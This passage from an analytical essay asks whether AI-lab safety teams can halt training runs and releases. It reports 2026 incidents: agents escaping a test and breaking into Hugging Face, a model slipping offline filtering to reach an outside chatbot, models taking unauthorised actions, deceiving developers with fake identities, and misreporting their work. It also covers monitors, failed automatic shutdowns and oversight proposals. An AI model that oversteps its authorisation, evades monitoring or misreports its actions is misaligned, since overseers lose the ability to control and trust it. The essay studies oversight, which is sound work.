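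The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further by giving a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving decisions to train or release a model, together with the chief executive, and of telling the board about serious breaches. Because the company needs the officer's approval, the officer has more power than an adviser. Anthropic had given the post in October 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan knows the models well and nobody could dismiss him as an outsider, but he is also one of the people most responsible for building them.

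Anthropic had also promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company based its argument on what happens when one developer pauses to add safeguards and the rest carry on. Its rules now reflect the same belief about rivals that keeps many worried researchers at work. Anthropic can still pause, and later did, but employees who want a pause can no longer cite a promise to do so.

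Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model came close to a dangerous level of ability, an internal council had to approve the plan for dealing with it. The company could not make the model generally available until a council accepted the case that it was safe. The framework gave no named official a veto.

Staff with a purely advisory role can still stop a project, as both of Royer's exit champions did, but neither of them faced a launch a few weeks away.

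### How the frameworks compare with other industries

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of what the frameworks lacked was already in at least one competitor's framework.

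Independent oversight was especially weak. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, which earned it 75% on that criterion. Cohere, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 got 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In Keil's study, the audit manager who got a dangerous computer system cancelled had a formal route to the board, which most of these frameworks don't describe.

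Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies did not commit to major steps. Under a typical framework, the company "may consider" pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

These scores measure documents, and a company might stop more or less often than its documents promise. The benchmark also came partly from the assessors, since Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, had led the earlier work that proposed it. Anthropic, which received the top score, weakened its promise to pause about two months after the assessment appeared.

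The law may discourage clear promises. California's SB-53 makes large developers publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A promise to consider something is hard to violate, so companies can reduce their legal risk by promising less. The fine is also small compared with what a large developer can spend on a single incident. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing alone to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

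In August 2026, OpenAI said that it too was rewriting its framework, so the division of roles set out in 2025 may not last.

### Training runs

#### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's longest halt began after its agents escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped frontier models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the work job by job to decide what could safely resume.

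OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. This training makes models good at long tasks but can also teach them to cheat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause on 18 August but gave no dates for it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the pause to July, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, dated it to August.

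Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff were testing Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. On 6 August they concluded that they could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. A model gets that rating if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

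The halt was partial. Smaller training runs continued under the new controls, as did other research and work on customer products. The table shows what happened to the rest.

| Work | On 18 August | By 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two-week pause over | Continuing under stricter controls |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold | Restarted on 28 August |
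| Astra training and tests that fell short of the new security rules | Much of it still paused | No full account published |
| Smaller experimental runs | Not listed separately | Some still on hold |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted once the new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI had also said that before restarting it would collect more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. It did not publish a pass mark for that evidence, so outsiders can't tell how close the run came to failing, or whether it could have failed.

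A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause had delayed Astra's release by a number of weeks. The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The break-in, rather than a safety team, forced the first part of OpenAI's response. The company's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and it widened the monitoring only after the break-in. The restrictions of 7 August are a better example of the framework working, since they followed a test result within a day and Astra itself had harmed nobody. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*). Altman said that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety.

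OpenAI's three posts on Astra don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. They say only that "we" concluded and "we" paused. Safety staff might have proposed the pause and met no resistance, or Altman might have ordered it before anyone asked for it.

He had other reasons to do so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit and thought even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If Freedman is right, safety staff had some influence over the decision even if nobody consulted them.

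#### A rule that stops a run by default

The August changes included something close to real authority to stop a run. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the run.

OpenAI's rule reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the people who want to continue to show that nothing is wrong. At Essilor, work on the lens continued until the sceptics could show that it would fail. Suppose OpenAI's system raises 100 such alarms, five of them real, and staff can clear 80 of the 95 false ones in time. They would pause 20 runs, 15 of them needlessly. A company would soon regret cancelling products with that error rate, but it can restart a paused training run the same afternoon.

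The rule failed a serious test on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in the filtering of the internet's address system and used it to consult an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

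The August rule seems to have covered this run. If so, staff should have paused it about two hours sooner. The detection worked, and a person eventually stopped the run, but it isn't public why the person who saw the alert didn't stop it straight away. They may have been unsure about the alarm, believed the machine had already stopped the run, or doubted their own authority to stop it.

Five days later OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any other use of them with tools. An incident forced the pause, though accounts differ on which one. Press reports linked it to several incidents OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites. OpenAI's own incident report linked it to the escape of 20 September.

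OpenAI said it would resume after checking its repairs and trying harder to break them. It has not said publicly and clearly when each kind of work restarted, though it launched new frontier models within eight weeks. OpenAI said it would permanently end the training run of the model that escaped and start a new one with better alignment training. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a lab abandoning a training run rather than pausing it.

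#### Anthropic's two pauses

Anthropic said in a post at the start of September that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model had kept believing it was in a simulation even after encountering evidence of a live internet connection, which Anthropic called "motivated reasoning".

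On 14 August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Going by its later account, it was probably pausing some of its training at about the same time, or had just finished. The two statements can both be true, since a company may pause when its rules don't require it to, but the August statement would have given any reader the wrong idea of what Anthropic was doing.

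Some people in the industry thought both companies had paused because of the July letter, in which lab employees asked for ways to slow AI development. Nolan quotes a pseudonymous commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who called the pauses a success for the letter but hoped that next time the labs would act "proactively" instead of waiting for a loss of control.

Anthropic's next delay was closer to that. In his November essay rejecting a general halt to AI development, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

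As far as outsiders can tell, an executive made this choice. Some staff had been asking for a pause in training, but Amodei did not say whether a safety team had requested the delay or would have to approve the restart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The effect could be this small because research that continues during a delay can make the postponed run better when it starts, and Anthropic's competitors don't have to wait. The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process, so the exact number deserves little weight.

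It also leaves out the work that a delay allows. Six more weeks of work on security could be valuable even if they barely change when dangerous models arrive, as long as security is better by then.

### Releases

#### From Mythos Preview to Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged too good at hacking to offer to everyone. It gave the model to selected organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less certain that the model had improved at finding them. Anthropic therefore had grounds for concern, though outsiders could dispute how much.

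Anthropic restricted the model because of its abilities. Staff must have measured those abilities, but the company did not say who first proposed holding the model back or whether anybody objected. The restriction on models of this kind was also fairly short. In June, about two months later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

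The American government then intervened at Anthropic and OpenAI, and no safety team had to win an argument in either case. Anthropic had not stopped its Fable and Mythos models itself, but the White House ordered it in June to suspend their use over national security concerns and later eased the restrictions, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 when the White House asked, but objected to making such requests permanent practice.

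OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a framework can lead a company to release a model as well as hold it back. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that the model met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough to release it. Two days later it launched GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had broadly deployed. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

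Part of the case for release was a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still pass 100 such tests in a row about one time in 20.

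Within four weeks of the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results may overstate what it would do in real use, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. These simulations put the model in different situations from the earlier tests, and a safety team that had seen only the earlier results would have had good reason to approve the release.

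#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of safety evidence stopping a release came on 28 September. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would carry out without human help. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch.

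Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the launch because the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One measured whether the model did only what a user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model with both faults is harder to supervise than a model with only one, since it may do something it shouldn't and then leave it out of its report.

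Jain said that the new version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. This is a familiar problem in training. Rewarding a model for finishing a difficult job also rewards it for getting past obstacles, including some that were put there deliberately.

NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. So the researchers found the problem, and Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly defended the delay. It is not known who made the decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, Altman or someone he had appointed would have made it on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI did not say whether it followed that process. Jain may have made the decision, persuaded those who did, or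 simply been the best person to explain it.

The standard is equally unclear, because OpenAI didn't publish the scores or say what would have been good enough. If the standard was to do no worse than GPT-6 Astra, it depended on a model whose own behaviour the British tests had just called into question.

The believers in *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* always had a reason to launch anyway, and OpenAI had several. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with accepting these drawbacks. He doubts that the announcement was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He still thinks it is wrong for a private company to make such a decision alone.

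The case doesn't fully show whether safety teams can stop a model that works well and that customers want, which is the hardest question about them. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is dangerous, but it is also a bad assistant, and a business that used one to manage its accounts would soon complain. OpenAI's commercial interest may therefore have at least partly matched its safety staff's advice. A stricter test would be a model that was dangerous because it obeyed its users perfectly.

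#### What happened to the model

News reports variously called the model cancelled, scrapped or delayed, and each term is defensible. OpenAI did not launch that version, but it said it would keep the base model, which came from the expensive first stage of training, and use it for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults.

On 26 October the company published a safety document for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model ignores warnings or deceives users, failings close to those Jain had described. Terra shares its version number with the shelved model, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

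GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI withdrew its predecessor. It is presumably one of the later versions the company had in mind, though outsiders can't easily confirm that it reuses the same base. If it is one, customers who had expected an upgrade in October waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for it.

The new model was at least as dangerous in some respects. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, and High for both biology and chemistry and the ability to help improve AI. These ratings measure what a model can do, whereas Jain objected to what GPT-6.1 tended to do. A company can correct a model's tendencies while capabilities keep growing.

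Seven weeks to repair a model is a reasonable result for a safety team if OpenAI didn't give way, as Essilor did over the third version of its lens. Whether it did depends on how GPT-6.2 performed on the two evaluations its predecessor failed, compared with a standard OpenAI has not published.

### Who caused the stops

The table sorts the stops of 2026 by their main cause, though several had more than one. The last column is only as reliable as the companies' own accounts.

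| Stop | What it affected | Main cause | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Release | The model's hacking ability | Anthropic, no individual named |
| Fable and Mythos, June | Use of released and restricted models | National security concerns | The White House |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, summer | Training | An incident | OpenAI, with Altman defending it |
| Restrictions on Astra, August | Training, testing and release | Safety tests | OpenAI, no individual named |
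| Anthropic's pause, summer | Training | Two incidents | Anthropic, no individual named |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Training, testing and use with tools | An incident | OpenAI, no individual named |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Safety tests | OpenAI, with Jain explaining it |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Training | An executive's choice | Anthropic, announced by Amodei |

Safety tests had their clearest effect on single models. Until Anthropic's pause in November, broad pauses in training mostly came after a model had already done something alarming. This pattern would fit if a test result is enough to delay one model, but stopping a whole line of work takes an alarming incident. Eight cases are too few to be sure, and nearly all of them come from two companies.

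The list also leaves out every request that failed. From outside, a safety team that asked for three stops and got all three would look the same as one that asked for 30 and got three. We know about Essilor's director of research and manufacturing only because Royer interviewed his colleagues years later. Nobody has published a comparable study of a frontier lab, and staff who might contribute to one would have to consider confidentiality rules.

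### Programmes

No frontier lab has stopped building stronger models. During the summer's pauses, Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping", and both companies preferred to talk about pacing. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest training run. It released two more GPT-6 models in the second half of September, just before its second training pause, and was selling a better version of Astra by mid-November.

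The frameworks are partly responsible, because they apply to one model at a time. Safety staff can report that a model has dangerous abilities or that its safeguards are too weak, and the rules then require the company to add safeguards or wait. The frameworks provide no procedure for an employee who thinks the next five models will be too dangerous to build. Anthropic's old promise to pause came closest to covering that case, but the company has withdrawn it.

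Every halt in training came with conditions for restarting, such as better isolation or more monitoring. X encourages its teams to set kill criteria, but the labs have published none for AI development as a whole. When OpenAI paused for the second time, it said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, which implies that it also expected to resume.

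## Can a safety team be an exit champion?

Royer's exit champions ended projects they had no authority to cancel. A safety team that can only advise might do the same, if it meets Royer's conditions and a frontier lab is similar enough to Essilor or Lafarge.

### Royer's conditions

Safety teams do fairly well on the conditions that concern people and badly on those that concern evidence.

| Condition | Do safety teams meet it? | Reason |
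|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Yes | They test the models and report to the executives who approve a launch |
| Credibility | Often | OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers' tests |
| Hard data | For one model, but hardly for the programme | Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet |
| Agreed criteria | Barely | Labs write and revise their own thresholds, and often publish no pass mark |
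| Allies | Yes, though speaking up may be risky | More than 1,300 lab employees signed the July letter, but the staff OpenAI dismissed said former colleagues were afraid to speak |
| Persistence | Mixed | Hubinger and Marks have stayed to argue, while Leike and Robinson left |
| Motive | Yes | Some staff think the technology could kill everyone, themselves included |

Some sceptics at the labs get a much better hearing than the early critics at Essilor and Lafarge did. In the autumn of 2025, Hubinger wrote a document for his Anthropic colleagues about why he still worried about alignment, and a month later he posted a public version, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). The people he thanked for their comments included Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so one of the people who approved new models had heard Hubinger's doubts. But President Johnson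 also regularly heard George Ball's doubts about Vietnam, and he still escalated the war.

Safety staff also have a clearer motive for trying to stop a project than Royer could find for her exit champions, though those who own shares in their company have a reason to keep quiet.

#### Evidence without an agreed test

Believers and sceptics at Essilor could argue about the marketing study, but they agreed on what counted as a sale. AI researchers have no comparable measure of the danger that worries them most. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Labs publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. She also points out that companies don't make standardised claims about safety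 that outsiders could check.

Rare faults make this harder. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks. It would pass 10,000 tests in a row 99% of the time, but customers who gave it ten million tasks a day would see the fault about ten times daily.

The criteria also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more. But Royer wanted believers and sceptics to agree on the criteria, and a safety team can't rely on a limit that executives may change before a model reaches it.

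### Where the comparison strains

#### Harm to outsiders

Essilor was losing its own money on the lens, so its managers wanted to stop once they accepted the facts. A lab can profit from a model that harms other people, so its managers may want to continue even after they accept the facts.

Suppose a release would earn a lab $500 million and be worth another $500 million to its customers, but has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. If the lab would have to pay only $5 billion of that, its expected loss from an accident is $100 million, so it gains $400 million on average, while society as a whole, including the lab, loses $1 billion. The lab would have a financial reason to stop only if it expected to pay more than a quarter of the damage.

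The best reply is that dangerous models are often bad for business as well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI also lost weeks of work on Astra. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Can Say No?* that a hospital or bank can use AI in real decisions only as fast as it can defend them to patients or regulators. A lab that can show who checked its model should therefore win customers. They concede that this works only if buyers and investors ask who checked it. It also won't help with damage that nobody can trace to a particular model, or damage so great that no company could pay for it.

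#### Rivals

Essilor's losses ended when it gave up its lens, regardless of what Corning did next. But if an AI lab stops a project, people may still face the same danger from a competitor. Jackson thinks companies trailing the leaders, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have huge incentives to push past safety concerns.

How much this matters depends on what the lab is stopping. Withdrawing a model that gives deceptive reports about its work protects the people who would have used it, whatever rival labs do. But if the worry is an ability that every lab will soon reach, one lab stopping mostly delays it.

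Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the most demanding obligations take effect only once a set number of labs have signed, as many treaties do. An executive who would stop if rivals stopped could sign without risking much. Refusing to sign would suggest that rivals were not the only reason for continuing.

#### Helping a model to ship

Safety teams spend much of their time making models fit to release. Safeguards allowed OpenAI to launch Astra despite its Critical rating. People who have spent months on a safeguard want it to work, just as Essilor's researchers wanted their fix for the separating layers to save the lens.

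On the other hand, managers have more reason to listen to a team that usually finds a way to say yes than to one that always objects. Repairing a useful model is also often better than losing it. A lab can reduce the conflict of interest by dividing the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes separating the team that estimates risks from the people who manage them. The proposal is for a possible US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking), but a company could do the same.

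#### Belief in the mission

In his 2025 post, Hubinger judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but worried about later ones. Someone with this view has little reason to block today's release and can't yet test the later models that worry them. A safety team could therefore approve every model in good conscience while the lab moved closer to building the ones the team feared.

Anthropic's strategy makes a long pause still harder to propose. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own and had said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that he thinks a "race to the top" works far better if Anthropic stays at the frontier. A team that accepts this will weigh the danger of falling behind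 against whatever a pause might prevent.

Amodei's best evidence is a list of choices that he says required large sacrifices from Anthropic, including its support for California's SB-53 and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. Belief in a mission can clearly lead people to sacrifice for it. But none of those choices concerned whether Anthropic should keep building stronger models.

Believers could still agree in advance on what would change their minds. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests tracking whether faults such as deception get easier or harder to correct as models grow, and keeping the option to give up the race. A lab could decide, for example, to halt if its corrections worked less well on two successive generations of models. This would give the whole programme something like X's kill criteria, and a safety team could then collect the evidence without first rejecting the mission.

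### Making it easier to say no inside a lab

#### A name on every decision

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't say who made the decision in several of their stops in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every important decision to have a named owner and a written record, which the company completes before it acts. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. The public would see a summary. Objectors' names would stay private, but the name of any executive who overrode a warning would be published.

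They also want companies to count how many decisions people challenged and how many changed as a result. Outsiders could then see how often safety staff win and lose arguments.

A named executive may become more careful, or may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the defensive choice to a surgeon keeping the death rate down by refusing very sick patients. They would therefore judge whether the executive weighed the evidence and answered the warnings, rather than judging the outcome. This standard would also protect an executive who stopped a model that later proved safe.

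#### A formal way to disagree

The early critics at Essilor and Lafarge had no obvious place to take their objections after their colleagues dismissed them. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plant safety. An employee who disagrees on a technical question can submit the case to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal if they think the panel has not dealt with the concern.

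She distinguishes channels that only let people tell leaders about a disagreement from those that require the organisation to resolve it, and recommends the second kind. Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, and managers have occasionally retaliated despite rules against it. She therefore suggests that a representative speak for the objector, who can stay anonymous. Anonymity might not work on a small team, where colleagues could guess who had run a particular test. A lab would also have to find panel members who didn't share its belief in the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests internal auditors.

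She would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, through a designated colleague. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve any extension. The board would make the final decision. The designated colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

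Under this rule, a junior researcher needs only a serious worry to stop a run, and managers need a reason to restart it. Someone could use this power to sabotage the project, but an hour's halt would do little damage. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, but an automatic alarm triggers it, and nobody outside the company knows whether a researcher could invoke it on a hunch.

#### Auditors who report to the board

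Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers who run those controls. Banks and listed companies routinely have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors at a lab could examine: the models, the systems around them, such as monitoring and access controls, and how the company makes decisions.

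An auditor could find plenty of problems in the systems. One might have discovered before 20 September that OpenAI's automatic shutdown didn't work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of that name, notes that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its automatic filters. The gap affected its protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

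An audit of decisions would suit a company in Lafarge's position. At Lafarge, auditors would only have had to check whether the team had met the three conditions for building the factory, without judging the filler itself.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage their most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies choose who does this work. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that labs release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen about once every three releases. More frequent audits would take more of the safety team's time.

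Auditors also usually test a company against its own rules. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, an auditor could find that the company complied even if it never paused.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outside sceptic can add. METR has had varying amounts of access when examining Anthropic's own reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe.

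In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research. Anthropic based its case partly on a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and too poorly worded to show much about the overall risk, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

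In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on the danger that models would act against people's wishes (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

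They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

METR had much better access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the August report and a large amount of other internal data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

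| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research | The February report and some private material | Very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal August report | Low | Agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November, on automated research | The private August report and much other internal data | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

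METR accepted the rating each time but either found serious weaknesses in the case for it or doubted that the models were still below a threshold. Both executives who wanted to continue and staff who wanted to slow down could therefore cite the reviews. The October review gives those staff the stronger argument about the future. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, it should rise as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

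The reviews also took time. METR published its October and November reviews 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models in its November review. Both gaps are about as long as a lab typically takes to produce its next major model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long each generation takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before it has dealt with what it learned from the last one, but they don't think checking must always be faster than building.

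Outside scrutiny can also help before the reviewers have read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' behaviour and found three cases in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth case itself, but might not have found it when it did if it hadn't had to show METR its files.

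#### Access and independence

METR has had people inside Anthropic since October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and office space. Anthropic encourages its own staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. After the dismissals at OpenAI, this matters because a researcher is less likely to get into trouble for speaking frankly to evaluators if the company has publicly asked for it.

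Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review but did not, and it removed nothing from the review. The new terms drop the veto, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can still remove certain kinds of confidential information, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

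METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable aim, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden.

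In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

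METR's published criticisms count against the charge that it is too friendly with Anthropic. The criticism that METR lacks power is correct, though, because it can investigate, ask questions and publish its findings but can't make Anthropic act on them.

### From evaluator to supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving outsiders the power that METR lacks. Each lab would have a team of supervisors with an employee's access, independent funding and the authority to stop certain actions. The labs would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so no lab could punish its supervisors by cutting off their pay. The person with the authority to stop an action would not report to the lab's chief executive.

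A supervisor with a concern would take it first to a named senior person at the lab, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. If that failed, the supervisor could stop an action on a short, published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the list include starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a certain level of ability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The power to stop the third might have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, if someone had noticed in time what they were doing.

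A supervisor could act without persuading the believers, but it would sometimes stop a good model. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a fast appeals process, and emergency stops that end soon unless the independent body extends them.

They model the idea on bank supervision, which partly began as a private arrangement. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks formed a clearing house that examined members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed, and laws came later. AI labs could likewise start with a contract, but a company told to stop a project might withdraw rather than lose years of work. The independent body also doesn't exist yet.

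Having a power also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the theories they draw on don't prove their proposals would work. Three of the researchers also develop tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

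The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and much less demanding. Reuters reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord will add least at companies that already have safety teams and evaluators, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. Until then, the auditors will have no common standard to check against. If each company hires its own auditor, it may also choose a lenient one.

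### Should governments decide?

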